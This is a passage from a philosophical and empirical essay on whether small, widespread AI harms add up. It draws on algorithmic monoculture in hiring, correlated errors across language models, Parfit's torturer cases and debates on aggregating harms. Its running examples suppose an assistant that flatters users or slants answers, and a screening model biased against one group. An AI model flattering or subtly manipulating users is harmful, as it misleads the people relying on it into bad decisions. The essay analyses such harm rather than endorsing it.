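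A second dispute concerns what happens when a small effect recurs. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) rely on Robert Abelson's 1985 calculation about baseball. Batting skill has a correlation of only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet teams pay millions of dollars more for better batters because a typical player bats about 550 times a season and the advantage adds up. They reason that an agreeable new student who has 20 social encounters a day would reach 550 in less than a month. If agreeableness had a correlation of 0.05 with the success of each encounter, they expect that its effect on her popularity would be visible by then.

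It is easy to misread the baseball case as an effect that grows. If everything except skill is luck, and the luck is fresh each time, the correlation r for one turn at bat becomes, for the total of k turns,

R = √( k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²) )

which is about 0.80 for 550 turns. The expected difference in hits, though, grows in a straight line. A batter who succeeds 30% of the time will be about 55 hits ahead of one who succeeds 20% of the time after 550 turns, or a tenth of a hit per turn. The difference becomes easier to see because the luck averages out. In the terms of this subject, that is ordinary multiplication, and the formula H = N × p × s already covers it.

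The high correlation also depends on luck varying independently from one occasion to the next. If another lasting trait influenced the results, its effects would accumulate alongside those of skill. If that trait accounted for nine times as much variation as skill did, the correlation could never exceed 0.32, however long the season. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) criticizes Abelson's argument more broadly, concluding that his assumptions are restrictive, that psychological research is unlikely to meet them, and that a long-term effect can even be smaller than the effect on a single occasion.

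In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues object to the way researchers use the accumulation argument. They looked at 48 papers that cited a well-known defence of small effects. Of these, 31 cited it to justify a finding's importance, and none of the 48 considered reasons why the finding might not matter. Anvari and colleagues list several reasons an effect might shrink outside the laboratory: people get used to a stimulus, return to their usual level of happiness, or push back. In one of their examples, an experiment with a single observer could understate the effect of stereotyping, because a person whom many others stereotype may gradually come to fit the stereotype. The experiment could also overstate the effect, because people work to correct false impressions of themselves. Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who calls a small effect important to explain why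 these counterforces would be weak, and anyone who calls it unimportant to explain why they would be strong.

The two sides partly agree, since Funder and Ozer also say that some effects level off or reverse. They add that harm can accumulate even when the effect itself does not grow. Their example is a worker who comes home tired and slightly more likely to quarrel. She recovers by morning, but after two years of such evenings her marriage may have suffered. Flattery could work the same way. After a year of it, a user might be no more gullible than on the first day and still have had hundreds of chances to act on a bad plan.

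### The same user over time

The experiments with networks of model agents suggest that effects build up, and the field studies of nudges suggest that they fade, but neither shows what happens to someone who consults a flattering or slanted assistant every day.

A short trial would not show whether the harm to each user grows or fades over time. A one-week trial that finds one unit of harm per user is consistent with a yearly total of about two units if the effect halves every week, 52 if it stays constant, or 1,378 if it grows by one unit a week. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that researchers who care about a long-term effect should study it over the long term. For flattery, that would mean following the same users for months, alongside a comparison group whose assistant doesn't flatter them, and recording both what they decide and how they rate the answers.

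## What changes when every decision comes from the same model

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so about one person in the thousand gets no interview. If all ten use one model that always gives the same result for the same applicant, the chance is 50%, so 500 people get no interviews and the other 500 get ten each.

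Both arrangements produce 5,000 rejections, and the formula H = N × p × s gives the same answer for both as long as every rejection counts equally. In the running example, suppose again that everyone in group B sends ten applications. They lose 25,000 interviews to the half-point lean in either case. But the lean would leave about 50 more people from group B without any interview if ten independent employers all had it, compared with 2,500 more if the employers shared one model.

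Losing every interview is probably more than ten times as bad as losing one. If it adds harm equal to 50 lost interviews, the total harm is equivalent to about 27,500 lost interviews with independent employers and 150,000 with a shared model.

### Across employers, across applicants and over time

In that example, different employers' decisions about one applicant are correlated. A shared model also links the outcomes of applicants who never compete for the same job. Suppose nobody has audited the screening software, and its bias against group B is equally likely to be zero or one percentage point. If a thousand employers each used separate software with independent biases, about half the systems would be biased, and the total would nearly always fall between 23,000 and 27,000 lost interviews. If they all used one model, the total would be either zero or 50,000. The expected loss is 25,000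 interviews either way, but anyone who cares about the worst case has a reason to prefer the separate systems.

The model's errors stay correlated over time until someone notices and fixes it, so an applicant who reapplies with the same résumé before then gets the same decision. If the running example covers a year, applicants lose about 68 interviews a day to the lean. Fixing the model after one month limits the total to about 2,100 lost interviews, while fixing it after six months allows 12,500.

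### How a more accurate model can lead to worse hires

Employers can also lose from sharing a model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In the paper's model, employers can be worse off even without a disaster of that kind.

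Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's evaluator's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If two firms share a ranking of candidates, the firm that hires second always gets the second choice on the list. If it has its own equally accurate ranking, it gets its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best. A first choice is usually better than a second, so independence has some value. If an algorithm is accurate enough, its accuracy outweighs that value, and each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. But a firm that picks more accurately also leaves weaker candidates for its rival, and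 it has no reason to take that into account. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if both effects hold, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms adopt the algorithm yet make worse hires, on average, than if both had kept their human evaluators.

The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, the quality of the hires can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, it falls from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. The result fails for some patterns of error, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. For a mild tendency, incentives may matter more. If a model is accurate enough, each employer has a reason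 to adopt it even when all of them would be better off with variety.

### When exclusion wrongs the person excluded

In the conference version of *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision, such as an algorithm marking down a résumé for its typeface, need not wrong the person it misclassifies. An applicant marked down under one employer's odd rule can still apply to others. The moral problem arises when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the rule can then shut her out of a broad range of opportunities. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a related concern that the same people could lose out in many social allocations.

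If this is right, tolerance should depend on the share of a person's options that one model controls, and deployment volume is only a rough guide to that share. A model that screens 10 million applications could be one of many that an applicant meets, while one that screens 500 a year could decide for every employer in a small town. Large vendors often have both volume and share, though. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites the hiring-software company HireVue's 2021 count of 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. A bias against an ethnic group may also be wrong even in a single office, for reasons unrelated to scale.

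Raghavan later argued against the exclusion objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that the number of jobs does not depend on how many models the employers use. Suppose the ten employers have 60 jobs each. Then 400 of the 1,000 applicants will end up without a job whether or not the employers share a model, because someone with ten offers can accept only one, and the other nine employers then go further down their lists. Varied models would leave fewer people jobless only if every employer hired everyone above a fixed cut-off, and that would mean more jobs.

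The ten-employer example uses a fixed cut-off, so it exaggerates the effect on employment. It is more realistic for interviews, since one person can attend ten of them. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little, apart from practice and encouragement. But where people make the final decision, an interview also lets an applicant show that the model underrated her.

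A fixed number of jobs doesn't protect group B either. If the shared ranking places its members slightly too low, they get slightly fewer of the 600 jobs. Using ten rankings would help only if they leaned in different directions, so that their leans partly cancelled out. Hedden and Raghavan find no general answer to whether one shared algorithm is worse for groups than a mixture. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a single shared one is certain to shut a group out. If no available algorithm is that biased, a single shared one is certain not to shut any group out, but a mixture still could.

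They also doubt that a shared model would reject the same people year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent work. They add that using different models doesn't guarantee that different people are rejected each year. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, B gets no job, and B still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. That is possible, but the example doesn't show how often it happens, and new credentials will not help much against a tendency based on someone's dialect or age.

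### How alike different vendors' models are

Employers who buy from different vendors get less variety than they may expect if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

Independent failures would produce a ratio of 1. In the ten-employer example with one shared model, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or 512. In experiments on three datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, generally more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it.

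Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

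Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate résumés and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. The newest models in the test dated from 2024.

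Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separate models' agreement about qualifications from their shared biases. They gave newer models from ten vendors a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, asked which candidate to call back, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model were equally likely to favor either candidate, independently of the others, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The vendors' base models, which have only learned to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which turns a base model into a usable assistant, the models excluded 17.3%.

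Most of that increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what employers want from a screening tool. Race, sex and age together accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in the post-trained models' callback rates. Even so, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Age bias in individual models ranged from about 1 to 13 percentage points, so it was fairly mild in some, but because the biases mostly ran in the same direction, older candidates were nearly 40% more likely to be excluded. The profiles were short and the models were small enough to run on one processor, so the numbers may differ for real résumés and the largest commercial systems.

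The dialect comparison in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, which found similar bias across ten models, is weaker evidence. It measured the probabilities that models assign to adjectives, not actual hiring or housing decisions. Depending on the dialect, the differences were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those in a control that replaced dialect with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models' biases share a direction than that they cause any particular amount of harm.

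Forecasting offers a rough way to express how much independent judgment several models provide. If n forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could distort that estimate.

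### Randomising, varying or correcting the model

Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators measure how strongly different firms' biases correlate, and that firms use their own data for post-training instead of common public datasets. Variety has a downside if it means using worse models. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that employers collectively did best when they used the latest models from five developers, even though these were more alike than a random selection. Of the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared a single model, but the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random.

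Randomisation can spread rejections without requiring different models. In a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel favours having each firm randomise. She argues that people whom a shared model shuts out could reasonably object if a cheap alternative reduced exclusion instead of moving it to others. If each of the ten employers interviewed 20% of the applicants just below the cut-off and 80% of those just above it, someone just below would have an 89% chance of at least one interview instead of no chance. The employers would have to draw separately, because their decisions would still be correlated if a vendor drew once and sent everyone the result.

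Under the lottery, Group B would still score an eighth of a point lower and lose about 25,000 interviews in total, but fewer of its members would lose all ten. Hedden and Raghavan also question whether fairness calls for a lottery when some applicants are better qualified. If two applicants deserved chances of 90% and 10%, choosing the better one would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Their objection is weaker near the cut-off, where applicants' scores hardly differ and the small differences may not reflect merit.

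Hedden and Raghavan suggest using an ensemble, a single ranking that combines the judgments of many algorithms. In their simulations, it picked better candidates than either a single shared algorithm or a variety of separate ones, though they doubt it is always practical. Averaging would cancel biases that point in different directions but preserve any that the algorithms share. An applicant whom the combined ranking undervalued would still get the same result everywhere.

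A shared model is also easier to inspect. The records of one employer with 1,000 applicants from each group would seldom reveal the half-point gap. If a thousand such employers used one model and pooled their records, chance would typically move the difference in pass rates by only 0.07 percentage points, so the gap would be obvious. One correction would help applicants to all of them, while a thousand separate systems would each need an audit and a repair. This only works if someone has access to the pooled records and the authority to act on them.

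Some errors could stay hidden even then. Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They prove that, in a simple choice between two options, people who share all their information and always pick what looks best are more likely than people split into separate groups to misjudge, in the long run, which option is better. Hiring is less vulnerable, because firms competing for the same favourites must try other candidates too, but in their simulations separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one. Pooled records would show that a model passes fewer people from group B. But if the model did so because it underestimated how well they would do the job, the records would lack the evidence to correct it, because nobody would have hired the people it rejected.

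## Whether a harm nobody notices can be a wrong

An applicant whom the screening model wrongly rejects knows that she has lost an interview, though she will probably never learn why. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) regarded such harms as uncontroversial in *Reasons and Persons*. His example is a dose of radiation that causes someone to die of cancer many years later. The victim notices the cancer but may never discover its cause.

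An effect that is too small to notice is harder to judge. An assistant's praise might raise a user's confidence in her business plan by an amount she couldn't detect however hard she tried. Some people believe that effects that nobody could ever notice cannot make an act wrong. If they are right, giving any one flattering answer is not wrong, and it may seem to follow that giving a million of them is not wrong either.

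### Torturers with one victim or a thousand

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who at first have one victim each. Each victim is already in mild pain, and his torturer turns a switch on his machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns leave the victim in severe pain. Each torturer clearly acts wrongly, and the obvious reason is the total effect on his victim.

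Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Every victim's switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, none of the torturers would now be acting wrongly. Parfit thinks each acts just as wrongly as before.

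His case of the Drops of Water has the same structure, with a benefit instead of a harm. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water. The wounded men will share equally any water poured into a cart, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose a hundred people have poured in their pints and no man could notice another thousandth. If unnoticeable benefits gave nobody a reason to act, the other 900 could keep their water, and each man would drink a tenth of a pint instead of a whole one.

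Parfit offers two explanations of what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds slightly to the suffering of a thousand people, and in total causes as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. The second, which doesn't depend on unnoticed increases in pain, is that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, provided that the person acting knows this and expects enough others to take part.

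The two explanations lead to different conclusions about a man Parfit calls the Single Torturer. One morning he is the only torturer who turns up for work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, which increases their pain by too little for them to notice. If unnoticed increases in pain matter morally, he acts wrongly, but if the wrong lies in what a group does together, he does nothing wrong, because he acts alone.

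In 1984 Parfit recommended the explanation based on groups because fewer people would dispute it, although he was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly. He later moved away from the group explanation. In a later reprint of the book, quoted in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021), he asks how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects with other agents or "with Nature". He goes further in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), saying that moral theory never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

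### Whether some single press must hurt

Parfit uses the wounded men to argue that pain can ease or worsen without the sufferer noticing. Suppose that a man's thirst cannot become less painful unless he can notice the difference. Since he cannot notice what one person's water adds, his pain after 101 people have poured is at least as bad as it was after 100, his pain after 102 is at least as bad as after 101, and so on up to 1,000. This would mean that a whole pint relieves his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd.

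In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) explains how a person's pain could change without their noticing. To notice the change, they would have to compare the pain with a memory, and memory does not preserve every detail. Chappell also calculates that each press adds, on average, a thousandth of one victim's final pain to each of a thousand victims, so each press can be expected to cause as much pain as fully torturing one person.

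That figure is the average difference a press makes, not a torturer's share of the blame. Chappell shows how shares can mislead. If five people together save 100 lives, an equal division credits each with 20. But if four of them could have saved all 100, the fifth would have done better to save 10 other people on her own.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, finds unnoticed pain hard to take seriously, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He reaches much the same verdict on the torturers by looking for triggers. In one example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 is a trigger that prompts the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, which averages out to one chicken per purchase.

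Kagan argues that at least one press of a switch must change how the torture victim feels, even though none seems to. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when all thousand are on, so his answer must change somewhere in between. No torturer knows whether his own press will make the difference, so each should take into account the chance that it will.

In the same year, Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan had been too quick to rule out a series in which no single press adds to the pain the victim perceives. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, agrees with her. He imagines a victim who reports at some step that it feels the same as the step before, but that it does now hurt. Both reports can be accurate if neighbouring steps feel the same but distant ones do not. In the same way, each shade in a long row can look identical to the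 next, even though the row runs from green to orange.

Kagan anticipated something like this. Two neighbouring steps might be indistinguishable when the victim compares them directly, yet one might feel the same as no current while the other does not. Kagan counts that as a difference in feeling, while Spiekermann thinks Kagan confuses what victims report with what they experience. They disagree partly about words, since both accept that the victim's answer changes somewhere and that comparing neighbouring steps may not show where. But if Nefsky and Spiekermann are right, anyone who judges an act only by the felt difference it makes has no grounds to object to what any one of the Harmless Torturers does. That seems a better reason to doubt this way of judging acts than to excuse the torturers.

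### Judging a press by its combinations or its risks

Spiekermann therefore gives up the assumption that we should judge each act with everyone else's acts held fixed. Instead, he looks for the smallest sets of presses that a victim would notice. Suppose the victim always notices two extra presses but never one. Each press then belongs to many noticeable pairs, and it adds to the expected harm as long as it is uncertain whether the other press in some pair will happen. If the Harmless Torturers all choose at once, each acts wrongly.

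However, if 999 torturers have already pressed, no choices remain for the last press to combine with, and Spiekermann thinks that press is permissible. He says the same of a man who pours a pint of water into a flood whose size is already fixed. He offers this account only as a sketch, and it awkwardly implies that the last torturer would be innocent, although he adds exactly as much current as the first.

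Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, proposes replacing talk of unnoticed pain with probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers and epidemiologists use. A torturer's press that causes no pain may still bring the victim closer to feeling pain. It raises the probability of harm, and she counts that added risk as a harm in itself. On this view, each torturer is responsible for what his own press does, whether or not he belongs to a group.

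Her practical reason for avoiding group responsibility is that each contributor can deny that the others did their part. By her account, American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 American servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed compensation, but courts had awarded it to only ten men, because claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause an injury had taken place.

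By her method, the Harmless Torturers act wrongly, and showing this requires no theory about groups. The Single Torturer also acts wrongly if his press might push a victim past some further threshold. But the method requires an estimate of how risk rises with dose, and for very small doses that estimate can be as uncertain as it was for the airport scanners.

### One developer in place of a thousand torturers

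Much of the difficulty comes from there being a thousand torturers, each of whom can point out that the other 999 would have pressed anyway. A developer can't make this excuse for its own model's answers. Parfit observes in the 1988 draft that when he asks what he should do, other people's acts are part of the circumstances. But a developer deciding how an assistant will respond to business plans can't treat the assistant's other answers as circumstances, because the same decision shapes all of them. Removing the lean changes every answer at once, and the combined change may be easy to notice. So someone who judges acts only by their own noticeable effects can still object to the developer's choice.

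Spiekermann makes a similar point about driving. The emissions from one short pleasure drive may harm nobody perceptibly, but a critic can judge the driver's emissions over a whole year. Spiekermann considers the puzzle much harder when each contribution comes from a different person who acts only once. A deployed model is one of the easier cases because the same model makes all the contributions.

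The problem of separate agents can return if several companies' assistants have the same tendency, because each developer could say that its users would have heard the same flattery from a competitor. But each developer controls a very large number of answers, so its own contribution may be noticeable, unlike a single torturer's.

The comparison with torturers also depends on what the developer knows. Parfit's principle about groups applies to people who know they are contributing to suffering. A developer is not in that position if it releases a model with a tendency nobody could reasonably have found, but it is closer to that position if it has measured the tendency and leaves it in place. The argument therefore applies more directly to repairing a model than to first releasing it, although a developer could not excuse itself by refusing to look for such tendencies.

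Parfit thought that ignoring tiny effects made more sense in small communities, where people could affect only a few others and anyone who did great harm in total gave somebody good reason to complain. He contrasts this with a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other travellers by two seconds each. None of them has much of a complaint, but together they lose more than half an hour. A reviewer who judged the effect on each traveller separately, as the per-interaction standard would require, might miss the total loss.

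### One user nudged a thousand times, or a thousand users nudged once

Even with a single developer, it matters whether the effects fall on the same people. McMahan separates this question from the size of the total effect by adding two groups to Parfit's cases. He assumes that each shock is barely noticeable and that a thousand at once are agonizing. Each group below has a thousand members, and each member delivers a thousand shocks.

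| Group | What each member does | Shocks each victim receives | Total number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Torturers | 1,000 shocks to one person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless Torturers | 1 shock to each of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contributors | 2 shocks to each of 500 people | 500 | 2,000 |
| Inflictors | 1 shock to each of 1,000 people | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each group delivers a million shocks, but McMahan thinks the Inflictors act much less wrongly than the Harmless Torturers, because none of their victims suffers more than a slight annoyance. He finds it hard to believe that an Inflictor would be as bad as a Harmless Torturer even if she had five thousand victims. He thinks the seriousness of adding to someone's suffering depends partly on how badly off that person is. He thinks the Contributors are probably slightly less bad than the Harmless Torturers.

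An assistant that nudges one user a thousand times resembles a Traditional Torturer. If the nudges accumulate, which depends on how people respond to repetition, the user suffers a large and noticeable harm caused entirely by one developer's policy. Parfit and McMahan would both condemn this, as would anyone who counts only harms that people can notice. The harm here depends on how many answers each user receives, so the developer could have a serious problem even if the assistant had few users.

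Nudging a thousand users once each resembles what an Inflictor does only if the harm stays thinly spread. Suppose each flattering answer raises a user's confidence in a bad business plan by 0.02 points on a scale of 100, and people invest their savings once they reach 70. Users are equally likely to start anywhere between 50 and 70. A thousand nudges to one user add 20 points, enough to make her invest wherever she started. A single nudge makes a user invest only if she was already within 0.02 points of 70, and on average one user in a thousand is that close. So whether the thousand nudges go to one user or are spread across a thousand, the expected result is that one person loses her savings.

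McMahan's leniency towards the Inflictors would not extend to this case, because one person bears the whole loss even though nobody can identify her. The same is true of the screening model, because some applicants lose a whole interview. The harm is thinly spread only when the nudge can't change any user's decision, for example if a slanted answer very slightly lowers a thousand readers' opinion of a tax policy and none of them acts on it. Whether such effects matter in total depends on whether small harms to different people add up.

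Even a single nudge can contribute to a large harm if other sources push the same user in the same direction. McMahan thinks it makes no moral difference whether a torturer adds his shock to those of 999 colleagues or to the pain of 999 insect bites. His claim is about someone who adds to the pain knowingly and on purpose, and few developers do harm that way. But if it also applies to people who merely know they are adding to a harm, a developer should care whether a user reads its model's one slanted answer after 999 slanted articles. Spiekermann might excuse that answer, because the articles already exist and no longer depend on anyone's choice. An auditor applying McMahan's view would have to find out what else users read and hear, which would not be in the model's records.

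## Whether small harms to different people add up

Suppose an assistant's slanted answers slightly lower 100 million readers' opinion of a tax policy, and none of them acts on the change. Each reader suffers a trivial harm, and only the total could be serious. Parfit's Harmless Torturers are a poor guide to this case because each of their victims ends up in severe pain. The total matters only if aggregation is justified, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people when judging what ought to be done.

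### Football viewers and headaches

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) retells a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching it.

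Under full aggregation, we add up everyone's losses and pick the option with the smallest total, so Jones must wait if enough people are watching. Ten million viewers outweigh his pain if it is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, but not if it is a billion times as bad.

In 1997, Alastair Norcross also accepted that sparing enough people a mild headache can outweigh saving one life. The argument proceeds through a series of comparisons. One death seems less bad than paralysis for some very large number of people, which seems less bad than a slightly milder injury for a still larger number, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a step at which no number of people with the milder injury is large enough, or deny that "worse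 than" carries over.

Other philosophers think we should not add up harms to different people. If a million viewers each miss fifteen minutes of football, the total is more than 28 years, but no viewer misses more than fifteen minutes. Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object only on her own behalf. Jones's objection to being left on the floor is far stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so he should be rescued however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, one should save the life rather than prevent the headaches.

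Comparing people one at a time doesn't settle whom to help when the harms are equal but the groups differ in size. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two others, the one's claim ties with the claim of each of the two. John Taurek argued in 1977 that the rescuer may save either the one or the two. Parfit replied that larger numbers count for more because each person counts equally. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equal treatment supports neither view. Majority voting and a rule that gives everyone a veto both treat voters equally, but a larger group wins only under majority voting. Scanlon proposed that the additional person breaks the tie, so the rescuer should save the two. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, objects that this gives each person in the larger group the same claim whether they outnumber the others by one or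 by a billion.

### Adding only comparable harms

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a middle view, on which harms add up only if they are serious enough compared with what is at stake on the other side. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, explains how this view works. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Her claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. One then adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those with the largest total.

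Voorhoeve weighs a person's claim against a stranger's life only if that person could permissibly put her own claim first. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to prevent that, even if they could save a stranger's life instead, but someone about to get a headache may not. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can therefore take priority over saving a life, while preventing headaches cannot, however many there are. The football viewers' claims fail for the same reason.

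In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64% agreed with the middle view about both paraplegia and headaches. 31% would save the life in both cases, and about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh the life. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Popular answers can also be inconsistent with each other, and Joe Horton argued in 2018 that this combination leads to a fatal dilemma.

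Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, reconstructs the objection using an example about hospital wards. Suppose four lost limbs are as bad as one death, and four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia. Lost limbs are serious enough to count against a death, but lost fingers count only against paraplegia.

| Choice | One option prevents | The other prevents | The middle view favours |
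|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of wards | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Saving the limbs |
| Second pair of wards | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | Saving the fingers |
| Both pairs merged | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

If the merged choice follows the separate ones, the hospital should save the limbs and fingers. But in a choice between one death and 1,000 lost fingers, the hospital should prevent the death. Adding 100 cases of paraplegia to the death and only five lost limbs to the fingers would then reverse the decision, even though the side with the death gained more people with worse injuries. If the hospital should instead prevent the death and the paraplegia, two options that lose separately win when combined.

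Hart agrees that the reversal would be devastating, but accepts that two options that each lose on their own can win when combined. Lost fingers count against paraplegia but stop counting once a death is on the other side, so the harms interact. Similarly, a football team can have the weaker player in every position and still win if its players work well together. This seems to save the middle view from contradiction, but it makes the view harder to apply. A developer who reviews two corrections separately could reach a different verdict from one who reviews them as a single release, even though the effects on users are the same.

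### A year for one person or a minute for a million

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, challenges both the refusal to add and the middle view. He considers the claim that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. A hypothetical community of 1,051,201 people faces one choice for each member, between giving that member an extra year and giving each of the 1,051,200 others an extra minute.

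Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year of life. Choosing the minutes every time gives everyone 1,051,200 extra minutes, which is two years. Always favouring the larger individual benefit therefore leaves everyone with a year less of life. The same calculation applies to pain. If each choice spares one person a year of pain instead of sparing each of the others a minute, everyone suffers a year longer than necessary.

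One reply is that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is fine. Fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour may be fatal, even though one dose is harmless. But the danger of each dose depends on the doses before it, whereas the value of giving one person a year doesn't seem to depend on whether a neighbour has received one. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* (2021) offers a more general defence, in response to a related argument in Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020). Wu argues that the middle view conflicts only with certain principles linking single choices to series of choices, and that those principles are doubtful anyway, partly because they clash with the common belief that people may sometimes favour their own interests.

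A contractualist could also judge the whole series as one policy when she knows the choice will recur. Each person would then prefer two years to one, and nobody would need to add up benefits to different people. A contractualist who replies this way gives up the claim that the year should always take priority, at least where one policy governs every choice, as it does for a developer.

Parfit's result requires that everyone receives the large benefit in turn. Suppose a developer makes a thousand decisions a year, each of which takes a minute from every user to spare one person something serious. Each user loses almost seventeen hours, and most are never among the thousand who benefit. Whether the decisions are justified then depends on how to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains, and the iteration argument doesn't address that. It helps even less with the lean in the screening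 model, because the harm falls on group B every time.

### Chances beforehand and losses afterwards

The harms in all these cases are sure to happen, whereas the screening model lowers each applicant's chance of an interview. People who reject adding up harms to different people therefore have to decide whether an applicant's complaint is about the prior risk or the resulting loss. Everyone in group B can complain of a half-point lower chance if risk is what counts, but if losses count instead, the complaint belongs to those who miss an interview.

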